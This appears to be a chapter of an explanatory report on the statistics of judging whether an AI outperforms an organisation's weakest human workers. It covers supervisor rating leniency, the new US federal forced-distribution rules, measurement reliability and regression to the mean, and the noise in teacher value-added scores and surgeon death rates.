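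Unreliability in supervisors' ratings limits how strongly they can correlate with other measures of performance. If a count of resolved cases measured an agent's performance perfectly, ratings from one supervisor with a reliability of 0.65 could correlate with it at most √0.65, or 0.81. Averaging the ratings of four such supervisors, if their errors were unrelated, would raise the limit to 0.94. A correlation far below these limits suggests that the ratings and the count reflect different parts of the job, or that the count is noisy. The correlation alone doesn't show which measure better identifies the weakest agents.

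## Why do official ratings record so few weak performers?

An employer comparing an AI with its weakest agents will probably look at official ratings first, but in many organisations almost nobody has a low one. OPM's *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), a proposal to change how the US government rates its staff, reports that 64.4% of non-executive employees on the five-level scale received one of the top two ratings in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, while 0.5% received a rating below the middle level, "Fully Successful". At that rate, a support centre with 200 agents would have one low rating on file.

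Senior executives receive even higher ratings. About 96% of them received one of the top two ratings in 2023, according to OPM's *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025). In 2014, 80% of senior executives at the Department of Veterans Affairs received one of the top two ratings, despite a national scandal over manipulated waiting times at the department.

Agencies choose whom they hire, and some weak recruits leave early, so few of the remaining staff may fall short. Lopsided ratings therefore don't prove that supervisors are lenient. Leniency means rating people higher than their work merits, or higher than the rater believes they deserve. To detect the second kind, researchers have to compare supervisors' private opinions with the ratings they give.

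### What evaluators thought of their teachers

*Revisiting The Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017) examined official ratings of American schoolteachers. A 2009 study by The New Teacher Project had found that most school districts rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory, although 81% of administrators could identify an ineffective teacher in their school. Many states then replaced simple checklists with evaluations that used several rating levels and more evidence about each teacher's work.

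Kraft and Gilmour collected the new ratings from 24 states. In the median state, about 3% of teachers were rated below "Proficient", and across all the states only about 0.5% received the lowest rating. The share below Proficient ranged from 0.7% to 28.7% in New Mexico. Kraft and Gilmour argue that real differences between teachers can't fully explain such a wide range, so the design of each system and local habits must matter too.

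Kraft and Gilmour also surveyed evaluators, mostly principals and their deputies, in one large urban district. The evaluators estimated what share of their school's teachers truly performed at each level and predicted what share would officially receive each rating. The researchers then looked up the official ratings in the same schools.

| Teachers below Proficient | 2012/13 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|
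| In the evaluators' own judgement | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| In the evaluators' predictions | 23.6% | 13.0% |
| In the official ratings | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The first survey covered 107 evaluators in 58 schools, and the second covered 157 in 66 schools. In both years the evaluators expected the official ratings to be more favorable than their own opinions, but they underestimated the difference.

The 27.1% shows that evaluators held back low ratings they thought teachers deserved. It doesn't measure how many teachers were weak, because the evaluators estimated percentages for a whole school without going through the teachers by name, and some may have had harsh standards. Evaluators also rated twice as many teachers "Needs Improvement" halfway through the year, when less depended on the ratings, as they did at the end. Some of those teachers may have improved in between, but Kraft and Gilmour's interviews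 suggested that the main reason for the drop was the higher stakes of the final ratings.

### Why supervisors avoid low ratings

Kraft and Gilmour interviewed 24 of the district's principals, and 14 cited lack of time as a reason for not giving a low rating. Each teacher rated below Proficient needed a detailed improvement plan and two to four unannounced observations. One elementary school principal admitted rating some teachers Proficient in areas where they needed improvement, because two or three others needed help more and there wasn't time to write plans for everyone. The number of low ratings at that school therefore depended partly on the principal's workload.

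Some principals thought a low rating would do harm. They gave new teachers the benefit of the doubt, or worried that a teacher who felt threatened would stop listening to advice. Six said it was hard to tell people that their work was poor. Three mentioned concerns that a disproportionate number of non-white teachers would receive low ratings.

A low rating could also start the dismissal process, and two principals hesitated to give one because they feared the district would send a worse replacement. Another principal avoided giving a teacher a negative evaluation because she had agreed to leave, and the evaluation would have kept her at the school for another year of formal procedure. Her personnel file would not show that the principal considered her a poor teacher.

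The same pressures exist outside schools. OPM argues that federal supervisors inflate ratings to avoid critical conversations and having to defend a rating in arbitration, and that new supervisors get too little training in dealing with poor performance.

*Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies to measure how much a rating's purpose affects the score. Ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay or promotion, were nearly one-third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or for helping employees develop. At the support centre, that would be about 3 points. Adding this to every agent's score would reduce the share below the entry standard of 60 from 16% to just under 10%.

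The gap in Kraft and Gilmour's district was much larger. If teachers' performance follows a bell curve, evaluators would have to raise every teacher's rating by about 0.9 standard deviations to cut the share below Proficient from 27.1% to 6.6%. The interviews suggest instead that evaluators mostly raised the ratings of teachers just below Proficient.

Adding 3 points to everyone's score leaves the agents in the same order, so an analyst can still find the weakest. But if supervisors raise only the weaker agents to "meets expectations", those agents get the same rating as competent colleagues, and the analyst can't separate them again by subtracting a constant.

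Even uniform leniency distorts a comparison if it applies only to the humans. Raters have less reason to be lenient with an AI, because nobody has to give it bad news face to face or write it an improvement plan. Three points of leniency would raise the human agents' recorded 10th percentile from 57.2 to 60.2. An AI with an honest score of 59 would then appear to be below the 10th percentile, although it is actually above it.

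### Limits on how many people can get each rating

Some employers respond to leniency with forced distribution, which fixes or limits the share of workers who can receive particular ratings. Jack Welch, who ran General Electric, popularised a 20–70–10 split, in which the top 20% get the largest rewards, the middle 70% get coaching, and the bottom 10% are classed as low performers. A quota like this guarantees that somebody gets a low rating, but supervisors may still pick the wrong people.

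The US government long prohibited forced distribution. In 1995 OPM kept the ban because it had concluded that the practice was incompatible with effective performance management. OPM has since ended the ban, for senior executives in October 2025 and for most other staff on 6 August 2026, as its director announced in a memo (Kupor, 2026, *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule*).

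The new rule lets OPM set shares for any rating level, but so far OPM has limited only high ratings. Agencies don't have to rate any particular percentage of their staff "Unacceptable", according to OPM's *Questions and Answers on 5 CFR part 430, subpart B Final Regulations*. In September 2026 OPM set a 40% cap on high ratings and called it "a ceiling, not a target", according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). The cap covers the top two levels, according to Newhouse's *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* (2026).

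A cap on high ratings could make weak workers harder to find, for example if exactly 40% of staff received the top two ratings and supervisors gave no more low ratings than before.

| Rating | 2022–24 | With 40% in the top two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Top two levels | 64.4% | 40% |
| Fully Successful | 35.1% | 59.5% |
| Below Fully Successful | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If supervisors ranked people correctly, the old ratings separated roughly the weakest third from everyone else. Under the cap, a worker at the 10th percentile gets the same rating as the median worker. The cap may well help the government decide who deserves a bonus, but an evaluator trying to identify the weakest workers would learn less from the capped ratings.

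Other parts of the rule do make low ratings easier to give. A supervisor no longer needs a more senior manager's approval to rate someone Unacceptable, unless the agency requires it, and employees generally can't challenge ratings through union grievances once existing contracts expire.

But the rule also abolishes Level 2, the rating between Unacceptable and Fully Successful, from January 2027. OPM considers the level illogical because it covers people who aren't doing the job satisfactorily but can't be removed for it. Without it, a supervisor whose employee falls slightly short must choose between Unacceptable and Fully Successful (Level 3). OPM tells employees that they need at least Level 3 to avoid an improvement plan and stay eligible for regular pay increases. If federal supervisors are as reluctant to give low ratings as the principals were, many people who would have received Level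 2 will be rated Fully Successful.

### Objections to forced distribution

The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, objects that the new system will rate employees against one another and not on their ability, knowledge and skill. The union argues in FEDmanager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle* that the system has "all the earmarks of a popularity contest". An organisation of employment lawyers raised a related objection to the rule for senior executives, arguing that a curve forces some people whose work merits a 4 or a 5 to accept a 3. OPM replied that a system in which 96% of executives get the highest ratings isn't accurate either.

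If 60% of staff really exceed the standard, a 40% cap gives a fifth of the workforce too low a rating, but if only 20% do, the old ratings were badly inflated. We can't tell from the ratings alone which is true.

OPM has better support for its claim that people judge others more accurately by comparing them than by scoring each one alone. Heneman found that supervisors' comparisons of workers match records of results more closely than separate scores do. But this is an argument for ranking staff, which an employer can do without requiring any fixed share to be rated good or bad.

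Early reports suggest that the cap is causing friction. Heckman (2026) reports in *‘A rushed and complicated system.’* that managers are "playing a numbers game". One division of the tax agency warned staff who might get lower ratings against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" (Heckman (2026), in *IRS says it needs top performers*). Wagner (2026) reports in *‘It’s The Price is Right’* that, according to a whistleblower, managers at the immigration agency USCIS had a forced distribution months before the government lifted the ban. In all these cases, an employee's rating could fall without any change in their work, so comparing ratings from before and after the cap would be misleading.

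Research on whether forced distribution improves performance is mixed. OPM cites a 2010 experiment by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka as evidence that forced distribution counters leniency. But Government Executive's *OPM formally proposes limiting top performance ratings for federal workers* reports that when the experimenters introduced a forced distribution partway through, performance rose briefly and then dropped sharply. The researchers thought participants lost motivation because they could no longer get the grades and bonuses they had earned before. OPM also cites a 2024 review of 41 articles, in which some studies found more accurate ratings and better organisational performance, while others found discrimination, perceived unfairness and less knowledge sharing.

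*Forced Distribution Rating Systems and the Improvement of Workforce Potential* (Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith, 2005) reports a computer simulation of companies that fire a fixed share of their workers each year, those with the lowest ratings, and replace them with the most promising applicants. The researchers varied the share fired, the reliability of the ratings, how well the company could predict applicants' performance, and how many people left voluntarily. The workforce improved noticeably, mostly in the first several years, and the size of the improvement depended largely on the share fired.

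The simulation measured the potential of the people employed. It left out any damage that yearly dismissals might do to morale or cooperation, which is what critics of forced ranking mostly worry about, so it can't show that real companies would benefit. But it does show that the gains shrink because, once the weakest workers have gone, the lowest-rated people who remain are closer in ability to their likely replacements. Those remaining workers are also harder for an AI to outperform.

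### Comparing an AI with "our lowest-rated staff"

Lenient supervisors give low ratings only in a few unusual cases. They have to decide that a low rating is worth the paperwork and the argument, perhaps because the work is dreadful or because they don't get along with the employee. If the 0.5% with low ratings really were the weakest, their average score on the support centre's scale would be about 41, compared with 52.5 for the weakest tenth. An AI that scored 45 could truthfully be described as outperforming the centre's low-rated agents, even though it did worse than almost everyone who works there.

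A quota has the opposite fault. It labels a fixed share of staff as low performers, whether or not their work is weak. If only 2% of the support centre's 200 agents did unacceptable work, a 10% quota would label 20 people as low performers, at least 16 of whom were doing acceptable work.

Applying the quota team by team adds another error, because the worst performer on a randomly formed team of 10 often isn't among the weakest tenth of the workforce. If 20 such teams each had to name one low performer and every supervisor judged perfectly, about seven of the centre's weakest 20 agents would still avoid a low rating because a teammate was weaker, and seven better agents would get one instead. A quota for the whole centre avoids this error but requires comparing agents whose supervisors may not be equally strict.

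An employer would do better to ask supervisors, in confidence, to rank all the agents whose work they know, and to promise that the ranking will not affect anyone's pay or job. Supervisors would then have less reason to be lenient and no quota to fill. But if they doubt the promise and suspect the ranking will decide whom the AI replaces, they have as much reason to protect their staff as in an official appraisal.

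## How often are the lowest-rated workers really the weakest?

Even supervisors who score every agent honestly will put some of the wrong people at the bottom. An agent can land in the lowest-rated tenth by being weak, by being unlucky with the calls or the supervisor, or both. Two recent meta-analyses found that supervisors' ratings have an average reliability of 0.65. At that reliability, about 57% of the lowest-rated tenth are truly among the weakest tenth. Rating errors also make the group as a whole look worse than it is, so an AI can beat these agents' scores without doing better work than they do.

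### How error spreads the scores out

With a reliability of 0.65, true differences between agents account for 65 of the 100 points of variance in the support centre's scores, and error for the other 35. Taking square roots gives

true standard deviation = observed standard deviation × √reliability

The square root of 0.65 is 0.806, so the true scores have a standard deviation of 8.1 points instead of 10. Their 10th percentile is therefore 59.7, compared with 57.2 for the recorded scores. Error also pushes more agents below any fixed standard near the bottom. About 32 of the 200 agents have a recorded score below the entry standard of 60, but only about 21 have a true score below it.

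A second formula gives the true score to expect from an agent with a particular recorded score. The straight line that best predicts true scores from recorded ones has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the recorded scores. Error is uncorrelated with the true scores, so the covariance is just the variance of the true scores, 65. The slope is therefore 65 ÷ 100, which is the reliability:

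expected true score = mean + reliability × (recorded score − mean)

*An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability* (Lewis, 2018) derives this formula from a model in which true scores and errors both follow bell curves, and credits it to Kelley. An agent with a recorded score of 55 is 15 points below the mean of 70, but the agent's expected true score is only 9.75 points below it, at 60.25. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean. About ten times as many agents have a true score near 60 as near 50, so a recorded 55 more often comes from an adequate agent who had a bad quarter than from a poor agent who had a good one. If a different supervisor scored the lowest-rated agents again, their scores would on average be closer to 70, an effect called regression to the mean.

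The formula gives an average, and individual agents' true scores vary around it with a standard deviation equal to the observed standard deviation × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), or 4.8 points here. The agent who scored 55 could easily have a true score anywhere from 51 to 70.

### An AI with a true score of 57

Suppose the centre scores an AI on so many conversations that its score of 57 has almost no error. The lowest tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. Whether the AI does better than "the weakest tenth" depends on which scores and which agents the centre compares it with.

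| Compared with | Points below the mean | Average | Does the AI win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scores of the lowest-rated tenth | 17.55 | 52.5 | yes |
| True scores of those same agents | 17.55 × 0.65 | 58.6 | no |
| True scores of the genuinely weakest tenth | 17.55 × √0.65 | 55.9 | yes |

The last row shows the fair test of the claim. A centre can't run it directly because it doesn't know which agents are really the weakest, so it will probably use one of the other two tests.

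*Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) explains the problem with choosing a group by its recorded scores. The standard model assumes that errors average zero in any group chosen without looking at those scores. Picking the lowest scores breaks that condition because it tends to pick agents with negative errors. In the bottom tenth, the errors average −6.1 points. Comparing the AI with these agents' recorded scores treats their bad luck as poor work and sets the standard 3.4 points too low.

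Comparing the AI with the same agents' later work removes the effect of bad luck, but the group still includes some better agents who had a bad quarter and omits some of the weakest, who had a good one. The group's true average is therefore 2.7 points higher than that of the actual weakest tenth, so the AI has to meet a higher standard than the claim requires.

That higher standard is still the right one for some decisions. If the centre dismisses its 20 lowest-rated agents and gives their work to the AI, it replaces work with an average true score of 58.6 with work that scores 57. Quality falls, even though the AI outperforms the average of the truly weakest tenth. The centre would gain only if it could identify the weakest agents.

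About 11 of the 200 agents have true scores below 57, so the AI is better than they are. But the AI is more likely than not to be better than a particular agent only if that agent's recorded score is below 50, and just four or five agents score that low. The centre can be fairly sure that several more agents are weaker than the AI, but it can't tell which ones.

Regression to the mean can also make a useless remedy look effective. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* describes this problem in early trials of cell therapies, where patients who enrol when their symptoms are bad would tend to improve anyway. It uses the bell curve to estimate how much they would improve without treatment. If the centre gave its lowest-rated tenth an AI assistant and had a different supervisor score them the next quarter, their average would rise by about 6 points even if the assistant had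 no effect.

### Where the AI appears to rank

At the support centre, the true 5th percentile is 56.7, but about 9% of agents have recorded scores below that because bad luck lowered some better agents' scores. If an AI's score has almost no error, an AI at the true 5th percentile therefore appears to be at the 9th.

| AI's true percentile | Apparent percentile among recorded scores |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3rd |
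| 5th | 9th |
| 10th | 15th |
| 25th | 29th |
| 50th | 50th |
| 75th | 71st |
| 90th | 85th |
| 95th | 91st |

This method makes a weak AI look better than it is, but it makes an AI above the median look worse, because good luck pushes some agents' scores above the AI's.

Shrinking every agent's score and then ranking the AI among the shrunken scores would overcorrect for this. The shrunken scores have a standard deviation of only 6.5 points, which puts their 10th percentile at 61.7, when the true one is 59.7. In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) found the same pattern in estimates of how much 86 elementary schools in North Carolina raised their pupils' test scores. The raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121, the shrunken ones 0.097, and the true effects an estimated 0.109. They advise researchers who want the true spread to estimate it directly. For the centre, that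 means using the first formula to find the 10th percentile and the second to judge a particular agent.

### How many of the bottom tenth belong there

In 1939 Taylor and Russell asked a similar question about hiring: what share of the applicants selected by a test will succeed? The answer depends on the cut-offs for the test and for success, and on how closely the test correlates with success. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the formula for two measures that follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes their relationship. The share of those selected who succeed is the probability of passing both cut-offs divided by the probability of passing the test cut-off.

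For the lowest-rated workers, the two measures are the recorded score and the true score, and both cut-offs are at the lowest 10%. The correlation between them is the square root of the reliability, or 0.81 when the reliability is 0.65. The formula gives these shares:

| Reliability | Of the lowest-rated tenth: truly in the weakest tenth | Truly in the weakest fifth | Truly above average |
|---|---|---|---|
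| 0.5 | 47% | 70% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 57% | 80% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 97% | almost none |

At a reliability of 0.65, 11 of the 20 lowest-rated agents are truly among the weakest 20, and the other nine of the weakest 20 have higher ratings. Most of the agents wrongly placed in the lowest-rated group are still close to the weakest 20. Four-fifths of the group are in the weakest fifth of all agents, and it would be unusual for even one of the 20 to be above average. Averaging two supervisors' ratings raises the share of the group who are truly among the weakest 20 from 57% to 67%, and averaging four raises it to 76%, if the supervisors' errors are unrelated.

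Health researchers have estimated similar error rates for real scores. *Missing data and chance variation in public reporting of cancer stage* examines a target that rewarded local health bodies in England if at least 60% of the year's tumours were diagnosed at an early stage. In a simulation based on real data, 40 of the 209 bodies met the target, but only 21 of those had a long-run rate of 60% or more. Another eight bodies had a long-run rate that high but missed the target. With two and a half years of data, enough for a reliability of 0.7 in most areas, 23 bodies would meet the target deservedly and 11 by luck. With nine years of data and a reliability of 0.9, the figures would be 25 and 5. The target rewards the highest rates, but the same arithmetic applies to identifying the lowest.

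*Physician Cost Profiling* (2010) estimated the errors an insurer would make if it labelled the quarter of doctors with the lowest cost scores as "lower cost". About 22% of all doctors would get the wrong label, compared with 37.5% if the insurer picked a quarter at random. If half of the 22% were doctors wrongly labelled "lower cost", they would make up about 44% of the doctors with that label.

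Shrinking the scores doesn't help identify the weakest workers if all the scores are equally precise. It moves every score towards the same mean by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. When Hull and Kolesár used shrunken instead of raw estimates to pick the top and bottom quarters of 172 grades in elementary schools, only six changed status, because the precision of the estimates varied little.

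### If the scores don't follow a bell curve

Lewis writes that the model's assumptions "certainly do not hold, except for simulated data", but still considers the formulas useful. *Regressive research*, a critique of psychologists who select participants by their scores after an experiment, points out that regression to the mean can occur even when scores don't follow a bell curve. Hull and Kolesár show that the shrinkage formula gives the best straight-line prediction for a distribution of any shape, because it depends only on means and variances. But the best straight line for the whole workforce can still be wrong for people at the very bottom.

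Tweedie's formula allows for other shapes. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve but makes no assumption about the true scores:

expected true score = recorded score + error variance × slope

The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the density of recorded scores rises at that score, roughly the fractional increase in the number of agents with each extra point. At 55 on the centre's bell curve the slope is 0.15, so the correction is 35 × 0.15 = 5.25 points, which gives 60.25 as before. If the centre had a long tail of weak agents and the slope at 55 were only 0.05, the correction would be 1.75 points and the expected true score 56.75, so the agent's low score would mostly reflect real weakness. Geneticists use the formula for a similar problem that arises when they pick the largest of many noisy effects, according to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections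 for Winner's Curse*.

A centre with 200 agents would struggle to use this more flexible method at the low end, because only about 13 would score below 55, too few to estimate a slope well. In the North Carolina data, the extra flexibility made little difference. Estimates that allowed any shape correlated above 0.99 with those based on a bell curve, although they pulled the lowest elementary schools somewhat closer to the average. *Misclassification Risk of Tier-Based Physician Quality Performance Systems* used a model designed for pass rates in place of a bell curve, and estimated that between 4.5% and 25.7% of doctors would land in the wrong tier, depending on the measure and the scoring system. Large classification errors therefore don't depend on assuming a bell curve.

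The bell curve is a poor model if a few people are far worse than everyone else. If 196 agents have a true score of 70, four have a true score of 30, and errors have a standard deviation of 8.3, the reliability is only 0.31 because most agents have the same true score. The four weakest agents would still usually have the four lowest scores, but the shrinkage formula would give an agent who scored 30 an expected true score of 57. *The profile inter‐unit reliability* (He, Dahlerus and colleagues, 2019) discusses dialysis clinics and makes the general point that a measure with a reliability close to zero can still be useful for identifying extreme providers.

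Even with perfect bell curves, shrinkage makes scores less accurate for the weakest people while making them more accurate for most others. Hull and Kolesár work out where shrinkage starts to reduce accuracy. With a reliability of 0.65, the shrunken score is on average a worse estimate than the raw score for anyone whose true score is more than about 1.6 true standard deviations from the mean. At the centre, this includes agents with true scores below about 57, for whom a fair comparison with the AI matters most. The centre can't just leave these agents' scores unshrunk, because it doesn't know which of the low scorers they are.

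### If weak workers' scores are noisier

New agents are likely to be weaker than experienced ones, and their scores are noisier because they have fewer scored calls. Suppose 80% of the centre's agents are experienced, with an average true score of 72 and an error variance of 25. The other 20% are new, with an average true score of 62 and an error variance of 75. If the true scores in each group have a standard deviation of 7, the centre's scores still have a mean of 70, a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.65.

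Now take an experienced agent who scores 55 and a new agent who scores 54.

| Estimate of the true score | Experienced agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 55 | 54 |
| Shrunk towards the centre's mean, 70 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
| Shrunk towards the agent's own group | 60.7 | 58.8 |

The standard correction pulls the new agent's noisy score far towards a mean that doesn't suit new agents. This makes the experienced agent look weaker, although the raw scores had the order right. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) warns that in such cases, selections based on corrected scores can be worse than those based on raw scores. It proposes letting the mean and spread used in the correction depend on how precise each score is.

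Hull and Kolesár found that the lowest-performing middle schools in North Carolina had the noisiest estimates. When they accounted for this, their estimate of the true standard deviation across schools fell from 0.143 to between 0.090 and 0.095, so part of the apparent long tail of bad schools was noise.

A worker's shrunken score depends on which group's mean it is shrunk towards. Brennan points out that a person has as many shrunken scores as groups they belong to. An agent who is new, works the night shift and is on the billing team could have a different estimate for each group. An employer that picks the group after seeing the results could make almost any agent look better or worse.

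Unequal precision also limits how much an employer can learn from one overall reliability figure. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings*, a study of 28 measures at 4,452 hospitals, found that more reliable measures produced more reproducible rankings only after the researchers excluded hospitals with fewer than 500 cases. Gu and Koenker (2020) complain of a "league table mentality" in *Invidious Comparisons*, where they develop selection rules for measurements of unequal precision and try them on American kidney dialysis centres.

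This complication affects the AI example less than it affects the ranking of individual agents. In the mixture of new and experienced agents described above, the lowest-rated tenth average 51.1 on recorded score and 58.1 on true score, while the truly weakest tenth average 55.2 on true score. An AI with a true score of 57 gets the same three results as before.

### If the same bias returns every year

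The calculations so far treat any consistent difference in scores as a real difference in performance. But an agent who always gets the hardest queue, or whose supervisor always underrates them, has a consistently low score for reasons that have little to do with skill.

In the 1996 meta-analysis, two ratings by the same supervisor correlated 0.81. If the same were true at the support centre and the original supervisors scored the lowest-rated tenth again, the group's average would rise from 52.5 to only 55.8, compared with 58.6 if different supervisors scored them. The AI, which scored 57, would seem to beat these agents both times the original supervisors scored them, and the centre might take the second result as confirmation of the first.

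Bias that all the supervisors share is harder to detect. In the earlier example of such a bias, performance accounted for only 50 of the 65 points of variance that looked like true differences. If the supervisors' mistake is to ignore that the same agents get hard queues every quarter, the share of the lowest-rated tenth who truly belong there drops from 57% to 47%. Their next scores, on the same queues, would still average 58.6, but they would average 61.2 if everyone's calls were equally hard. The truly weakest tenth would average 57.6, so an AI that scored 57 on a fair mix of calls would now do worse than they do. Even with unlimited scores, about a third of the lowest-rated tenth wouldn't belong there.

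*Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* warns that reliability estimates can be too high when researchers don't adjust properly for differences between patients. Similarly, He and colleagues treat high reliability as a possible sign of incomplete adjustment.

Some evaluators look for people who score badly year after year. *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups* (Nguyen, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2021) followed 353 American physician groups for four years on ten measures of care for diabetes and cardiovascular disease. The share of groups in the bottom quarter all four years would be 0.4% if each year's results were pure chance and 25% if the ranking never changed. The actual share ranged from 1.1% to 11.1% across the measures, and was generally higher for the more reliable ones.

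Four bad years in a row are unlikely to be just bad luck, but they could still reflect a lasting disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for patients' health and for social conditions in their neighbourhoods, but caution that unmeasured differences could still put a group on the list. A support centre, unlike a medical practice, can move agents between queues and supervisors at random. If an agent's scores recover after the move, the old queue or supervisor was probably part of the problem.

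## Do output records identify weak performers better than ratings?

A count of resolved calls doesn't depend on whether a supervisor likes an agent or wants to avoid an awkward conversation. Chance also has little effect on the count if the counted event is common. Suppose the support centre's agents resolve 70% of their calls on average, and each takes 1,000 calls a quarter. Chance alone would give an agent's quarterly resolution rate a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. If agents' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the quarterly rate has a reliability of 0.92, compared with about 0.65 for one supervisor's rating.

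Many jobs don't produce records like this. A primary school teacher may have only one class a year, and most surgeons lose very few patients. Researchers have studied both professions' records closely because schools and hospitals wanted to use them to find weak performers.

### Teachers' value-added scores

Pupils' test results are a poor measure of teaching on their own, because some classes start the year far ahead of others. A value-added model predicts each pupil's result from earlier results and sometimes from other information about the pupil. It then credits the teacher with the difference:

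value-added = average of (actual result − predicted result) across the teacher's pupils

If a class is predicted to average 60 and averages 63, the teacher's value-added is +3. Part of that may be luck, since a few pupils having a good day can shift the average of a small class.

Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, calculated how often such luck would lead a school system to misjudge a teacher. They used a hypothesis test in which the school system assumes a teacher is average unless the teacher's value-added falls below a cut-off. A false alarm is flagging a teacher who is truly average, and a miss is failing to flag one who is worse than average by a set amount. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses. When the cut-off makes the two errors equally likely, each has a probability of about 25% with three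 years of data and 35% with one year.

Tripling the data divides the typical error in a teacher's score by √3, which is just enough to reduce a 35% error rate to 25%. By the same arithmetic, reaching 10% would take about 11 years of data, and a teacher's performance can change a lot in that time.

These rates apply to borderline teachers, who are either exactly average or exactly the set amount below average. The system would rarely flag an excellent teacher or miss a very poor one. Across all teachers, Schochet and Chiang estimate overall error rates of about 10% with three years of data and 20% with one.

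The share of flagged teachers who are wrongly flagged is a different figure, because it also depends on how many teachers are weak. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 teachers are worse than average by the set amount, and the other 900 are average. If the district misses 25% of the weak teachers and flags 25% of the average ones, it would flag 75 weak teachers and 225 average ones, so three-quarters of the flagged teachers would be average.

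Early scores also predict later ones poorly. Goldhaber and Loeb, in *What Do We Know About the Tradeoffs Associated with Teacher Misclassifications*, cite data on maths teachers in North Carolina. Only 32% of those who scored in the lowest fifth before tenure did so afterwards, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But the later scores were noisy too, so the early scores were right more often than 32% suggests. If both sets of scores followed bell curves and were equally noisy, and no teacher's true performance changed, about 45% of those in the early lowest fifth were truly among the weakest fifth. The equivalent figure for supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.65 is 65%, though that calculation treats any bias supervisors share as true performance.

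Goldhaber and Loeb still defend value-added scores, because schools have to make personnel decisions (even automatically renewing a contract is one) and the other information they use may be worse. For example, 2.8% of teachers who failed a licensing test later had very low value-added, compared with 1.8% of those who passed, so the test did little to predict low value-added. Few of the teachers whom value-added wrongly placed at the bottom turned out to be among the best.

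Goldhaber and Loeb's argument is strongest if a school cares mainly about test results. Value-added has an advantage in predicting later value-added because both come from the same kind of test. They accept that value-added may be no better at predicting other aspects of teaching.

### Surgeons' death rates and statistical power

England's National Health Service (NHS) first published death rates for individual surgeons in June 2013. Whether such figures can reveal a poor surgeon depends on their statistical power, the probability that a test flags someone whose performance really is poor by a given amount. With 60% power, the test would find six out of ten such surgeons on average. Power is higher when a surgeon has done more operations, when deaths are more common, and when the surgeon's death rate is further above average.

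Walker and colleagues calculated in 2013 how many surgeons do enough operations for their death rates to reveal poor performance. According to a statement from the researchers' university, LSHTM's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), about three-quarters of surgeons did enough hip fracture or heart operations over three years, but only 17% did enough bowel cancer operations and 9% enough operations to remove the stomach or oesophagus. A typical bowel cancer surgeon did about 10 operations a year and would have needed ten times as many to give a 60% chance of detecting poor performance.

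Using five years of data raised the share with enough operations to about a third in those two specialties. But pooling several years treats a surgeon's skill as constant, a drawback the researchers acknowledged, according to Healio (2013). A surgeon who had become dangerous in the past year could look safe because the previous four years were good.

*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) used the published figures to calculate statistical power for six kinds of operation, including these four.

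| Operation | National death rate | Typical operations per surgeon | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 3.0% | 55 | about 20% for three times the national rate |
| Stomach or oesophageal cancer | 2.4% | 23 | below 20% for four times |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | below 20% for five times |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | below 20% for five times |

Across the 55 bowel operations, which cover three years, an average surgeon would expect between one and two deaths, and a surgeon with three times the national rate would expect five. Harrison and colleagues count a surgeon's results as unusually bad from seven deaths, which the surgeon with the tripled rate has only about a 22% chance of reaching. With 200 operations, the limit is 13 deaths and that surgeon would expect 18, so the chance of detection is about 92%. Harrison and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detection requires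 more than 200 operations over the three years.

A hospital could catch more poor surgeons by investigating at five deaths instead of seven, which would raise the chance of detecting a poor surgeon over 55 operations to 56%. But if all 742 surgeons in the bowel cancer data did 55 operations each and had exactly average death rates, a limit of five would flag about 18 of them, compared with about one for a limit of seven.

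Deaths from thyroid surgery are so rare that even a whole career of operations probably wouldn't reveal a surgeon whose death rate is five times the average.

All but one of the surgeons in the published figures had acceptable results, but this is not very reassuring because the tests have so little power to detect poor performance. Suppose 5% of bowel surgeons really have three times the national death rate. A surgeon who has stayed below the limit for 55 operations still has a 3.9% chance of being one of them. After 200 operations below the limit, the chance is about 0.4%.

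Likewise, an AI that makes a serious mistake in 5% of conversations has a 21% chance of making none in 30 test conversations.

Both research teams recommend judging individual surgeons by more common outcomes and reporting rare outcomes for a whole team or hospital. Complications and readmissions occur more often than deaths, so they give more information about each surgeon. Team results are also less noisy, but they can't show who on the team is weakest.

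### Harder cases, worse equipment and better colleagues

More data doesn't help identify weak performers if a worker's results are low for reasons other than performance. A surgeon who takes the sickest patients, for example, will lose more of them. The BMJ reported that when the NHS planned to publish surgeons' results, the British Medical Association, a doctors' union, warned that "simplistic league tables" might deter surgeons from complex, high-risk operations. A surgeon who avoided those operations would have better recorded results without operating any better.

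Sales records depend on territory, since a mediocre salesperson in a rich district can outsell a good one in a poor district. A machine operator with old equipment loses output to breakdowns. Night-shift support agents may get more emergencies and have nobody to ask for help. Harrison and colleagues also note that a poor surgeon may be difficult to identify if coworkers compensate.

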